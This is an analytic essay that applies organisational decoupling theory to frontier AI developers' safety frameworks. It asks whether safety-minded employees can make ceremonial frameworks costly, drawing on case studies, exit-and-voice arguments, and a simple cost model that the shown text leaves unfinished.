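# Safety-minded employees and the cost of ceremonial safety frameworks at AI developers

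## What is decoupling, and when is a safety framework ceremonial?

In the sociology of organisations, decoupling means creating and maintaining a gap between an organisation's formal policy and what it does. For example, a school may adopt a government standard while its teachers carry on as before, or a company may announce an environmental programme without changing how it runs its factories. Sociologists have studied decoupling since the 1970s in organisations including schools, charities and large corporations.

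Companies that build the most capable AI models now publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will test their models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and what safeguards they will then apply. Some of these frameworks may be for show. But many researchers at these companies took the job because of safety, and they read the framework, can find other work, and can speak in public. A policy for show might therefore be harder to maintain among them than a corporate sustainability policy usually is. Whether that's right depends partly on how decoupling works.

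### The argument of 1977

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, asked why organisations build so much formal structure if it doesn't direct the work. Theories of the time held that elaborate formal structures coordinate work efficiently, but researchers who observed organisations kept finding rules that staff broke, decisions that nobody carried out and inspections too vague to control anything.

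According to Meyer and Rowan, laws, courts, professions and public opinion shape ideas about what a properly run organisation has, such as a personnel department, an approved accounting method or a safety programme. They call these ideas myths because people take them for granted whether or not anyone has shown that they work. An organisation that adopts the expected elements looks responsible and modern. It gains legitimacy, money and better odds of survival, and it can answer a charge of negligence, even if the policies it adopts do nothing.

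Problems start when an organisation has to apply the policy to its daily work. General rules fit particular cases badly, and following them takes time and money. A bus company, for example, has to serve its required routes even if nobody rides. Rules from different sources also contradict each other. The organisation could refuse a rule, but it would lose the support that came with it. It could instead admit openly that the policy doesn't suit the work, or promise to reform later. Meyer and Rowan think both would damage its legitimacy, because an admission denies the policy's value and a promise of reform concedes that the present arrangement is no good.

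The organisation keeps the policy but separates it from the work. Managers delegate to professionals and don't look closely at what they do. Goals become vague, or the organisation focuses on activity instead of results. Hospitals, for example, treat patients but try to ignore cure rates. Inspection becomes a ritual, because a serious inspection would create a record of the gap between the policy and the work.

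The arrangement depends on confidence. Accrediting agencies, trustees and government bodies accept credentials and stated goals at face value, partly because this is more stable for them than checking. Staff also assume that colleagues are acting in good faith, overlook anomalies, and fix problems privately before anyone is embarrassed. Meyer and Rowan insist that this is not fraudulent. It may even be the best way to get good work from people whose official rules don't fit their job.

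### Who gains from the gap?

In that account the organisation as a whole benefits. Westphal and Zajac (2001), in *Decoupling Policy from Practice*, asked who inside it benefits. They followed large US corporations over six years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, when investors were pressing companies to show that they controlled their managers. A popular response was the share buyback plan, a written, board-approved policy to return cash to shareholders by buying the company's own stock. The plans stated how many shares to buy but not when, so a company could announce one and then buy little or no stock.

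Companies carried out less of their plans where the chief executive had more power over the board. Westphal and Zajac attribute this to executives wanting to keep control of the cash, which a strong board could prevent. The effect is statistically detectable but small. A one-point rise in the index of executive power, about one standard deviation, goes with a fall of 0.004 in a yearly measure of implementation that averages 0.09. Sharing directors with companies that had already decoupled their own plans mattered somewhat more, apparently because executives learned from their peers that they could get away with it.

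Westphal and Zajac's account only partly rivals the 1977 one, since they accept that decoupling may also serve the organisation. The difference still matters for AI developers. If decoupling protects the work, a gap between policy and practice should open wherever a safety rule hinders research. If it protects leaders, the size of the gap depends on who can overrule them, and a workforce that is hard to replace might help narrow it, much as an independent board does.

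*Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998), an earlier study of more than 400 corporations over ten years, found that merely symbolic reforms of executive pay could still win a good reaction from stockholders, and that they headed off more substantive reforms. Part of the reason may be that an investor who suspects a reform is empty still has to guess what other investors think. Private doubts don't move the share price while investors all expect each other to approve.

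### Two kinds of gap

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, use the term policy-practice decoupling for the gap described so far, where an organisation adopts a policy but doesn't carry it out. An example would be a developer that releases a model without finishing the tests its framework requires before release.

Bromley and Powell argue that a different gap, means-ends decoupling, has become more common and does more damage. The organisation carries out the policy, but the policy fails to achieve its stated purpose. They expect this where outsiders demand accountability and nobody knows exactly which activities produce the intended result. The organisation then becomes more complex internally, constantly reforms itself and diverts resources from its core goals.

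Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. A developer could run every test on its list, on time and honestly, and still miss a danger that wasn't on the list. An employee would find this harder to protest than a skipped test, because no one would have broken a rule.

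### What the theory assumes about audiences

Meyer and Rowan's argument requires that audiences reward the adoption of a policy as such, that outsiders who could inspect choose not to, and that insiders who notice the gap between policy and practice let it pass. Employees in this theory knowingly keep up appearances, mostly with good intentions. Staff have always known more than the public, so that alone can't make AI developers an exception. If they are one, it would have to be because their staff refuse to overlook what they know.

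In *Do Policymakers Mean What They Say?*, Ramoglou, Jayasekera and Soobaroyen (2024) also question decoupling theory's usual assumption that whoever promotes a policy wants it carried out. They argue that promoters often know as well as everyone else that the policy is a ritual, expect the organisation to adopt it for form's sake, and trust it to understand this without being told. They call this the institutional game.

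Their main case is an unnamed development charity whose UK head office introduced a count of "beneficiaries" to reassure donors. The Asia office took the count seriously and dropped subtler work for projects that raised the total. The number of toilets went up, with hardly any sign of better health. The UK director, who knew the policy was a ritual and had only wanted a figure that gave supporters some sense of scale, was frustrated to learn that employees had acted as though it were real.

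The argument needs care when applied to AI. It rests on theory and essentially one charity, and the person who knows about the gap between policy and practice is the policymaker. Ramoglou and colleagues also explicitly exclude policies that express an ethical commitment, and add that employees may be reluctant to go along with decoupling when the policy concerns social responsibility. A safety framework is hard to classify on these terms because it has an ethical purpose but works through thresholds and scores. Still, they show that people can know about a gap without objecting to it. A government that asked for frameworks might be content with the document, and so might a researcher who thinks the framework was always partly for show and that the real safety work happens elsewhere.

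### What a safety framework contains

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one that September and called it the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Most frameworks are mainly sets of if-then rules. They name capability thresholds, such as the point where a model could give a novice real help in building a biological weapon, and say when the company will test for them. If a model comes close to a threshold, the company promises to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it up) from theft and to add safeguards against misuse. If the safeguards fall short, it promises to hold back the release or stop development. The documents also cover oversight and how the company may revise them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025)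 counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of them set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. Some have since issued new versions. According to *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), Meta's is now called the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, after a revision that reached version 2.1 in October 2026.

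The outside pressure in Meyer and Rowan's first step is now partly legal. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows what counts as a violation. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws covering safety frameworks that New York and Illinois have also enacted.

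Laws of this kind are only as strict as the documents they point to. Stelling and colleagues gave the best framework, Anthropic's, a score of 34%, and the median was 18%. The frameworks qualify expensive steps, such as a pause, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". Half a year later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that five leading developers had fuller frameworks but with "weak teeth": they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and a clear statement of who decides. A low score doesn't make a framework ceremonial, because it reflects only the text, and a company may do more than it has written down. But a weak text makes it easier for a company to do less without anyone being able to prove it.

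### A test

A ceremonial framework is one that a company publishes for its effect on audiences and that does not alter decisions when following it would be costly. The first half of that definition concerns motive, which outsiders can't observe and which may well differ between the executive who signs the document and the researcher who drafts it. It is better to go by conduct, one clause at a time:

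1. Did the clause apply to an actual decision, at a moment when following it would have cost the company something, such as a delayed release?
2. Did the company decide differently because of it?
3. If not, did the company go on presenting the clause as in force?

A clause is ceremonial if the answers to the three questions are yes, no and yes, and a framework is ceremonial to the extent that its costly clauses get those answers. For many clauses, the answer to the first question is no. A developer that tests a model and finds it far below every threshold has not shown what it would do above one. The third question is needed because policies also fail for innocent reasons. Bromley, Hwang and Powell (2012), in *Decoupling revisited*, attribute unexecuted policies to a lack of will or a lack of capacity, and a company that openly says it ran out of time is at least not keeping up an appearance.

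At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Ten months after that deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed signatories that had not published one. This is policy-practice decoupling, but it is weaker evidence of ceremony than it looks, because a document takes little effort to write and a short delay may only mean that a small company had nobody to write it. After ten months that explanation is less convincing, and the signature itself starts to look ceremonial, though there is no framework yet to judge.

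A clause that a company revises in public is harder to judge. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's RSP between September 2023 and July 2026, including the February 2026 rewrite that dropped its commitment to pause. After an open revision, the answer to the third question is no, because the company has stopped claiming the clause. Policy and practice match again, and the company has taken the loss of legitimacy that Meyer and Rowan attach to admissions. But if a company rewrites each clause shortly before it would bind, the framework never alters a costly decision, which meets the second half of the definition even though the company never breaks a clause. To judge a revision fairly, outsiders need to know its date, the reasons given and something about which decision was coming up. Stelling and colleagues found that without change logs and reasons, outsiders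 can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

The clearest case of decoupling is a company silently ignoring a clause of its own framework, and the one outsiders are least likely to catch. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that it often remains unclear whether developers adhere to their frameworks, and names only Anthropic and G42 as having committed to commission outside reviews of compliance. Until such reviews are routine, the people who would have run a test are the most likely to know that a company skipped it.

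That is why employees might matter so much. The idea that they make a ceremonial framework harder to maintain rests on four premises. The first is that employees can see the gap between the framework and the company's practice, which is doubtful where the company compartmentalizes its work or the framework's wording is too vague to violate. The second is that they can speak about the gap, inside the company or outside. The third is that they can leave. The fourth is that the company loses something it values when safety-minded employees speak or leave. Safety-minded employees are those for whom the company's conduct on severe risk is a reason to join, stay, object or leave.

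## What happens when employees reject a ceremonial policy?

In Meyer and Rowan's theory, employees notice the gap between policy and practice but don't object. Later researchers found organisations where some employees did object, and the results varied widely. In one government agency, staff eventually made the organisation carry out the policy, which sociologists call recoupling. One business failed. In some companies, employees became cynical and behaved worse. In another, the people who believed most in the policy gave up and nothing changed. None of these studies is about an AI safety framework, and most follow a single organisation, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. They give some idea of what employees need, besides strong convictions, to affect a policy that exists for show.

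### How a budget formula came into use

Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-Communist country with about 120 staff. The agency adopted a budget formula for show. The formula calculated how much funding each recipient should get, but older officials still made the decisions, and funding often differed widely from the formula's results.

But someone had to do the formula's calculations, even if only for show. The agency hired analysts for this, and the analysts believed in the formula. At first this made little difference because they had no authority over the money. Then the old guard began to retire, the analysts rose into more senior posts, and in 2005 they put the formula into practice.

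Arguments that employees constrain a company usually have them speaking up or leaving. Tilcsik's analysts got their way by staying and rising. Several things had to be true for this to work:

- The ceremony needed specialists. If the agency could have kept up appearances with a document and a press officer, it would have had no reason to hire any believers.
- The specialists cared about the policy. An analyst who saw the formula as paperwork would have had no reason to enforce it after a promotion.
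- They stayed while their superiors ignored their results.
- The officials who preferred the old way left, and analysts took over their authority. The agency could have replaced the retiring officials with people who thought like them.
- The formula was still official policy, and it was exact enough to apply. It produced a figure that anyone could compare with the money actually paid. A policy of funding recipients "responsibly" would have given the analysts nothing definite to put into practice.

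The agency's size probably helped too, since a handful of promotions among 120 staff can change who decides. A government agency also has no competitors who could gain if it follows its own rules. Applying the formula must have cost some recipients money, but it's hard to see how it could have put the agency out of business. By contrast, a company that follows the expensive clauses of a safety framework has to delay a product while its rivals carry on.

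The sequence fits Tilcsik's explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that a new generation of officials would have modernised the budget even if the agency had never hired analysts for show. One case isn't enough to decide between them. This case also began in unusual circumstances, because the older generation had trained under a political system that had since collapsed. The agency finally followed its formula, but we can't tell from that whether the formula distributed money well.

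AI developers, like the agency, need specialists to run the tests that a safety framework describes, and many of the people who can run them care about the results. Retirements are less common at AI developers, because most of these companies are young and their founders often still lead them. Their researchers can also find other work easily. This makes a threat to leave more credible, but it may also weaken the researchers' position, because they are less likely to wait years for a promotion.

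### Recoupling by accident

Employees can also close a gap between policy and practice without realising that it was intended. In Sri Lanka, staff at the development charity that Ramoglou and colleagues studied didn't know that the head office's count of beneficiaries was ceremonial, so they took it at face value.

Recoupling can also do harm, as the charity's case shows. The budget analysts wanted what the formula was supposed to achieve, whereas the charity's staff delivered a number, and their work got worse. In Bromley and Powell's terms, the staff closed a policy-practice gap but opened a means-ends gap. A safety team could do the same in good faith if it came to treat a low score on a listed test as the goal.

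A ceremonial policy also depends on employees sharing an understanding that it is ceremonial, which leaders can't easily put in writing. New employees are the most likely to miss this. A company that hires quickly may dilute the influence of its committed staff, but it may also bring in people who read the safety framework literally because nobody has told them which parts the leadership takes seriously. This is speculative, and newcomers who watch how their colleagues behave will soon learn which parts those are.

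### A business that lost its own staff

*Difficult Decoupling* (Turco, 2012) is an ethnographic study, based on lengthy observation of daily life inside a company that offered support and services for new mothers. The study calls the company Motherhood, Inc. Earlier research on businesses that enter personal life had looked mainly at whether the public would find them distasteful. The public accepted Motherhood, Inc., but it failed because its employees resisted.

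Turco argues that a business of this kind has to decouple to succeed commercially, and that decoupling can make it harder to win over employees. Selling care works best if customers see the care and not the sales targets, and customers meet only the public side of the company. Staff have to provide the care and live with the commercial decisions, so they're well placed to notice when the two conflict. Those who joined to help mothers presumably mind the most.

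The gap at Motherhood, Inc. was between a caring public image and a commercial core, whereas at the government agency a formal policy went unused. Motherhood's employees objected to the commerce. The outcome also differed, because the business failed instead of reforming. The employees' resistance did damage without getting them what they wanted.

The study is the best evidence here that winning over outsiders may not be enough. It is weaker evidence that companies in general should fear employee resistance, because many businesses sell care for years without a staff revolt. Turco argues only that employees resist under particular conditions, and that decoupling is difficult when those conditions hold.

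An AI developer that recruits people with a mission and then competes for customers clearly resembles the service for new mothers. But if that service's staff stop believing in it, the service suffers, because customers are paying for their warmth. People who use an AI model don't depend in the same way on the convictions of the researchers who trained it. A disillusioned researcher could still hurt the company by working less hard or leaving for a competitor, but customers might never notice.

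### Employees who stop taking the policy seriously

The budget analysts objected to the ceremony because they wanted the policy carried out. Other employees can instead conclude from an empty policy that the rules don't matter. Both are ways of rejecting a ceremonial policy, but only the first puts pressure on the company to implement it.

*The Dangers of Decoupling* (MacLean and Behnam, 2010) describes the effects of the second reaction at a large US life insurance firm where deceptive sales practices had become widespread. The firm kept its compliance programme (the rules, training and checks meant to keep employees within the law) separate from its core business. The programme made the firm look properly run to outsiders, but employees stopped seeing it as legitimate, and misconduct became an established way of working. Eventually the firm lost its standing with outsiders.

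Meyer and Rowan thought decoupling could protect good work from unsuitable rules, but in the insurance case it protected bad work. The appearance of control, which MacLean and Behnam call a legitimacy façade, allowed the deception to become normal. The ceremonial programme eventually harmed the company, but this seems to have happened because outsiders learned of the misconduct. Until then, employees' low opinion of the programme had not forced the company to change course.

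The study works backwards from a scandal. This is a sensible way to build a theory, but it is poorly suited to estimating how often decoupling leads to scandal, because firms with equally ceremonial programmes but honest sales staff wouldn't have attracted the researchers' attention.

A later study, *When Organizations Don't Walk Their Talk* (MacLean, Litzky and Holderness, 2015), addresses part of this problem with a larger sample, a survey of 182 professionals in the pharmaceutical and financial services industries. Decoupling, which means adopting a formal ethics programme without really implementing it, was associated with lower opinions of the programme's legitimacy, more cynicism about the organisation and more unethical behaviour among employees. It was also associated with breach of the psychological contract, the feeling that an employer has broken the unwritten promises that came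 with the job.

MacLean and colleagues had predicted these links and report strong support for them, which suggests that the insurance firm wasn't an exception. The direction of cause is less certain. An empty ethics programme may encourage misconduct, but managers who tolerate misconduct may also let an ethics programme go unused. Pharmaceutical and financial companies are also heavily regulated, and their employees may expect more or less from a compliance programme than AI researchers expect from a safety framework.

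The idea of a broken psychological contract probably applies more to safety-minded employees than to most, since some of them took the job because of what the company said about risk. If they react as the professionals in the survey did, much of the harm from a ceremonial framework will be to safety itself. A tester who thinks no result could delay a release has less reason to look hard for problems. The company might not notice this harm until something went wrong.

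### When the believers quit

Employees in a similar position to Tilcsik's analysts were less lucky at a multinational with 200 plants and 40,000 employees, which Vo, Culié and Mounoud (2016) followed for four years in *Microfoundations of decoupling*. In 2001 the company made an acquisition that roughly doubled its size, and it wanted to assure financial analysts that it could manage the transition. A prestigious consulting firm recommended knowledge management, then a fashionable set of practices for getting employees to record and share what they know. The company announced this as a strategic priority, redesigned two internal websites and appointed a few knowledge managers, some of them part-time. Top managers also decided that the program had to be cheap and shouldn't change much.

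Hardly anyone used the websites. In 2006 the company abolished the post of chief knowledge officer and stopped talking about the programme, though the knowledge managers kept their positions. One of the researchers spent a day there every two weeks from 2004 to 2008, sitting in on meetings and visiting plants. The researcher then interviewed the seven most committed knowledge managers at length.

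All seven found the situation stressful, but they dealt with it differently. Two, whom Vo and colleagues call missionaries, believed in the programme and tried to carry it out as their bosses had described it, travelling to plants to give training and urging technical experts to contribute documents. One had a nervous breakdown and spent time in hospital, and both eventually quit. Two others, the opportunists, saw that the real mission was impossible and that nobody was checking, so they ran the website like a marketing campaign. Visits went up and their managers were pleased, but it remained unclear whether anyone was sharing more knowledge. Another two, the escapees, resented being part of a façade and did as little as they could. The last, the servant, knew the role was largely ceremonial but dutifully kept asking for documents and sending out emails, without worrying much about whether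 anyone read them.

The programme stayed ceremonial throughout, and most of these responses helped to keep it going. The opportunists gave managers a rising number to look at, and the escapees and the servant kept the posts filled. The people who minded most withdrew. Vo and colleagues complain that research on decoupling tends to show employees either as props or as successful champions of change, citing Tilcsik's "reformists" as an example of the latter. The missionaries in their own study had the same kind of conviction as Tilcsik's budget analysts but achieved nothing.

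Part of the difference was rank. One missionary had been at the company for three years and was trying to persuade experts who had been there for twenty-five. Those experts were not going to retire all at once, and the company had abolished the post of chief knowledge officer, the most obvious senior job for a believer. The tasks also differed. A few senior officials can apply a budget formula by deciding to, but sharing knowledge across 200 plants requires thousands of people to change their habits, and no promotion would have given a knowledge manager control over that.

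The study sorts only seven people into four categories, and one category contains a single person. Its subject, knowledge management, also isn't a moral cause. Few people outside the company would have cared if one of the missionaries had complained to a newspaper that nobody was using the website. An AI researcher who complains that nobody is using a safety test has a much larger audience, so the study is better evidence about what happens inside a company than about what happens once the dispute becomes public.

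### Ethics staff in technology companies

The closest precedent for safety staff at AI developers is the earlier ethics teams at technology companies. From about 2018, after a series of public scandals, many companies published AI principles on matters such as fairness and privacy and hired people to implement them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former members of such teams, and observed about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. The companies ranged from about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands.

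The ethics staff's main problem was a lack of authority, not open hostility. Interviewees said that product teams were mostly friendly and willing to help, but the ethics staff usually couldn't require a change before a launch and had no money of their own to replace or relabel a faulty dataset. So they relied on persuasion. One tried to find out which person on a team had the most influence. Another almost never used the words "fairness" or "ethics" and offered to help engineers make a better product. Ali and colleagues call these workers "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had to create support that the company hadn't given them.

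Three features of the companies worked against them. Companies put launch dates first, and teams often asked for an ethics review only at the end, when a serious change would mean delay. Companies also rewarded staff for improving measurable targets such as revenue or monthly users, and there was no agreed measure of fairness. One intern at a company that depended on keeping users engaged had to show that leaving the product alone would lose more money than slowing it down, but never saw evidence that strong. Finally, frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that employees relied on to persuade people, and the same intern had three bosses in three months.

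Raising a concern was therefore a personal risk. One man who had started the AI ethics work at his company left because he expected to be the one to discover a serious problem near a launch, with no protection if he had to blow the whistle. Many interviewees thought the risk was greater for people from marginalised groups. They pointed to Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google had made headlines.

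Most of this belongs with the cases of no effect, but there were also small recouplings. A review could change a product if it came early and the ethics worker had an ally on the team, but the next product might get no review. Ali and colleagues think this inconsistency is a reason not to dismiss the whole effort as "ethics washing", the common charge that companies hire ethicists only for their image. The study has a selection problem. The researchers contacted more than 150 people, and many refused, some because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. People with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk, although contented employees also have little reason to give an hour to a researcher.

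The interviews are now a few years old. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Earlier studies often described principles as decoupled from daily work, with fairness tests that began in "water cooler conversations" or after a public embarrassment. Since about 2023, researchers have found more dedicated jobs, mandatory checklists, internal audits and regular testing, which looks like considerable recoupling. But more than 120 of the 161 papers, from across the period, report that companies often give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

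The two findings are compatible. A company can make a fairness review routine and still release the product on schedule whatever the review finds. Policy and practice are then less decoupled than before, because the review takes place, but the review is still ceremonial. Deng and colleagues also can't say how much of the progress employees brought about. Individual advocates started many of the early practices, as one would expect from Tilcsik's story, but new regulation arrived in the same years, and practitioners in Europe often say they learned of these issues through regulation. Most of the evidence comes from interviews in which people describe their own work.

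*Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025), a paper on product managers who work with generative AI, points out that decoupling can come from employees as well as leaders. Staff who are unsure what a principle requires, or who are accountable for deadlines but not for ethics, may leave a policy unused without being told to. Ali and colleagues found something similar in a director who had never consulted the company's fairness team. The director saw no need to, believing that the company was well managed and that such problems rarely surfaced, although academics had repeatedly criticised that part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) adds an organisational reason, citing research that found weak and unaccountable decision-making to be a major obstacle to AI ethics work. When nobody is clearly responsible for a decision, a worried employee doesn't know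 whom to press.

Commitment to the work can lead employees to hold their company to its standards, or to quit. In interviews for *Organizational Culture as Material for Resistance*, employees and labour activists in technology and the media often believed strongly in their work and their industries while doubting the ethics of their managers. A company culture that instils loyalty also gives employees standards to hold the company to. Safety-minded employees would ideally have this disposition, but Vo and colleagues' missionaries had something close to it and were the ones who quit.

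### What made the difference

The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is that the budget analysts came to control the decision their policy was about, while the missionaries and the ethics workers had to persuade someone else. Belief in the policy doesn't distinguish them, because the analysts, the missionaries and many of the ethics workers all had it. Persuasion sometimes worked early on, when agreeing meant giving up little, but it tended to fail just before a launch, which is when a safety framework would have to constrain the developer.

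The wording of the policy also matters, because it determines what believers can do with authority once they have it. The analysts had a formula to apply, but the ethics workers had only principles, and when engineers asked them what score a model needed to count as fair, there was often no clear answer. Safety frameworks fall in between, with some definite thresholds and many phrases that leave the decision to the company's judgement. An exact rule is easier for employees to enforce, though the charity in Sri Lanka shows that it can also be the wrong rule.

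Whether rejection leads to failure or only to cynicism depends less on who controls the policy than on how much the organisation needs its employees to believe in it. Motherhood, Inc. was vulnerable because its employees' sincerity was close to being its product. The insurance firm could sell policies through people who thought its compliance programme was a joke, at least until outsiders noticed. AI developers are harder to place, because they need skilled researchers but it's not obvious how much they need those researchers to believe in their safety policies.

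Leaving had little effect in these studies. The missionaries quit and the knowledge management programme went on as before, and nothing suggests that the ethics worker who feared becoming a whistleblower changed his company by leaving. Their employers could leave these jobs empty, or fill them with more relaxed people, without slowing their main business. If an AI developer's safety staff are in the same position, their resignations may make a ceremonial framework easier to maintain, since the people most likely to object to it will have gone. The outcome could be different if the person leaving also builds the models, takes colleagues along, or can tell the public something it didn't know.

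## How can employees make a ceremonial framework costly?

Whether staff can impose consequences on an AI developer for a ceremonial framework depends on what they can do besides leave quietly. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who see an organisation getting worse can leave it, which he called exit, or object to what it is doing, which he called voice.

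When people leave (exit), managers learn that something is wrong but not what. Complaints (voice) can include the details, but they take effort and managers can ignore them. Managers listen more carefully to someone who could leave, but the people who care most about quality, and would have complained most effectively, often leave first. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways. When lorries began to compete with them, the customers who might have pressed for better service switched to lorries, and the railways, which could fall back on public money, stayed bad.

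Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives voice more time to work, but it can also keep them too long. A researcher who quits an AI developer still has to live with whatever the developer builds. Hirschman thought that as an organisation deteriorated, people in this position might become more convinced that they had to stay to prevent something worse. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that many safety researchers similarly feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their place.

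A threat to leave can work without anyone leaving, because managers who expect resignations may change the policy to keep their staff. The number of resignations is therefore a poor measure of how much the option to leave matters. But managers may also respond by making it harder to leave or complain.

### What staff can do

Ignoring a safety framework may first hurt a company's recruitment. A company known for doing so might have to pay safety-minded researchers more, or hire people who care less about safety. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) asks researchers to work elsewhere and suggests LawZero, a Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build safer AI. The governments of Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. The effect on recruitment is hard to observe because nobody counts the people who never applied. Applicants also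 know less about a company than its staff do, so they depend on what current and former employees tell them.

Departures harm a developer more when the employees' skills are scarce. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, argues that AI researchers have substantial bargaining power, as their high salaries suggest, and that employers who depend on their skills can't easily withstand a failure to reach a deal with them. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) makes a similar argument based on AI workers' mobility and the limited supply of talent.

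This bargaining power can decline. In *How Can Tech Workers Defeat the Oligarchy?* (Blanc, 2026), JS Tan, who organises tech workers, says that tech employers as a whole have turned against their workers since about 2022, when higher interest rates made them less willing to spend on salaries and perks. Tan says they also aimed layoffs at particular groups, including AI ethics teams. Researchers who can train the most capable models have probably kept more of their bargaining power than most tech workers.

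Employees can also object internally. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations, which the company promises to track and investigate. Employees may also ask for a summary of test results, with limits for sensitive information. Stelling and colleagues gave the company only 25% for its speak-up culture, because the framework doesn't guarantee anonymity or protection from retaliation. A complaint costs the company little money, but it leaves a record, which makes it harder for managers to say later that they didn't know.

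A few employees can withhold a sign-off that the framework requires before a release. The company then has to delay, find someone more willing, or go ahead with an objection on file. This gives an employee some of the control that Tilcsik's budget analysts had, though only until a manager reassigns the job. *Organizational Culture as Material for Resistance* describes a quieter option called strategic discretion, in which staff adjust how they do their jobs to make up for what they see as management's mistakes. For example, a tester might run a test that nobody asked for. The employees closest to a firm's core business tended to be the most active. That is discouraging if a developer treats safety testing as a side activity, but less so if the people who train the models are also worried.

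A single employee can tell outsiders that a company isn't following its safety framework, though the legality of doing so is complicated. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) noted that a company that releases a model without following its own safety protocol may not be breaking any law. In that case, a whistleblower law that covers only illegal conduct wouldn't protect the employee who reports it. California's Senate Bill 53 has since legally required large developers to follow their frameworks.

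Employees can quit and publicly explain why, as Benton did in September 2026 after leaving Anthropic's safety team to join METR. In the post, Benton warns about the whole industry but doesn't accuse Anthropic of breaking its framework. This kind of resignation may hurt a company's reputation, but it doesn't expose a particular gap between policy and practice.

Finally, employees can act together, which spreads the risk and makes it harder for managers to dismiss the complaint as one person's grievance. In 2018 Google employees pressed the company to withdraw from the US Defense Department's Project Maven. More recently, nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, as TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports. Managers often justify a concession by saying that a rival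 would make it anyway, which is harder to argue when the rival's staff are objecting too.

The number of signatures on a petition is a poor measure of the pressure it puts on an employer. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes a bigger petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government in July 2026 to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Senior executives signed it, and OpenAI issued a supportive statement, quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The petition may have influenced the government, but OpenAI can't have given up much by endorsing a request addressed to someone else.

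### Staff who vouch for the framework

Safety-minded employees can also make it easier for a company to keep a ceremonial framework. Outsiders who can't inspect the company may reason that respected safety researchers wouldn't work there if its framework were empty. Employees encourage this belief when they defend the framework to journalists or officials, and to some extent just by staying. They may do so honestly, since a researcher who runs one test carefully may assume that colleagues are equally careful with the rest.

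One person's complaint about a safety framework is less convincing if forty colleagues vouch for it, and officials who trust the staff may not ask for an independent inspection. An endorsement also carries more weight from someone who could easily find another job, so employees whose freedom to leave makes them a threat to the company are also the most useful to it as references. Outsiders can reasonably take some comfort from these employees' presence if they really would leave on discovering a gap between the framework and the company's practice, but that comfort is misplaced if they would stay or can't see the gap.

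How one weighs this affects whether safety-minded staff should quit, which became a public dispute in the autumn of 2026. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) opposes the view that companies should stop building advanced AI whatever their rivals do, and that their safety-minded employees should quit. He calls this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Alexander would prefer a global pause. Without one, he wants the leading companies to use any lead over less careful rivals for safety research before releasing anything, and to have strong teams working on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), which safety-minded employees weaken by quitting.

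Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a pause may fail and that someone should prepare for that, but thinks people who resign and raise the alarm help win one. He expects moderate versions of the strategy to do more good than harm even if no pause happens. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Alexander's fallback amounts in practice to the good companies accelerating because they trust themselves more than their rivals. Bengio grants that staying has advantages, such as access to information and resources that the public lacks, but argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough.

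Alexander's argument is weaker when the framework is ceremonial, because his fallback requires a company to give up a commercial lead when it is worth most, and such a company is unlikely to do that. A good alignment team would still be useful there, but it would also reassure outsiders about a promise the company wasn't going to keep. The case for staying is therefore much better for employees who can check whether the framework changes decisions.

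### A simple model

The costs are easier to compare in a formula. This one is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a company saves S dollars a year by keeping its framework ceremonial instead of following it. Ceremony pays when

S > nqR + PL

Here n is the number of safety-minded staff, q is the added chance that each leaves in a year because of the gap, and R is the cost of replacing one. The first term, nqR, is the expected cost of these departures. P is the chance that someone exposes the gap that year, and L is what the company loses if that happens.

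To find P, let v be the chance that a given employee sees the gap and s the chance that someone who sees it speaks. Each employee then exposes the gap with probability vs and doesn't with probability 1 − vs. If employees act independently, the chance that none of them exposes it is (1 − vs) multiplied by itself n times, so

P = 1 − (1 − vs)^n

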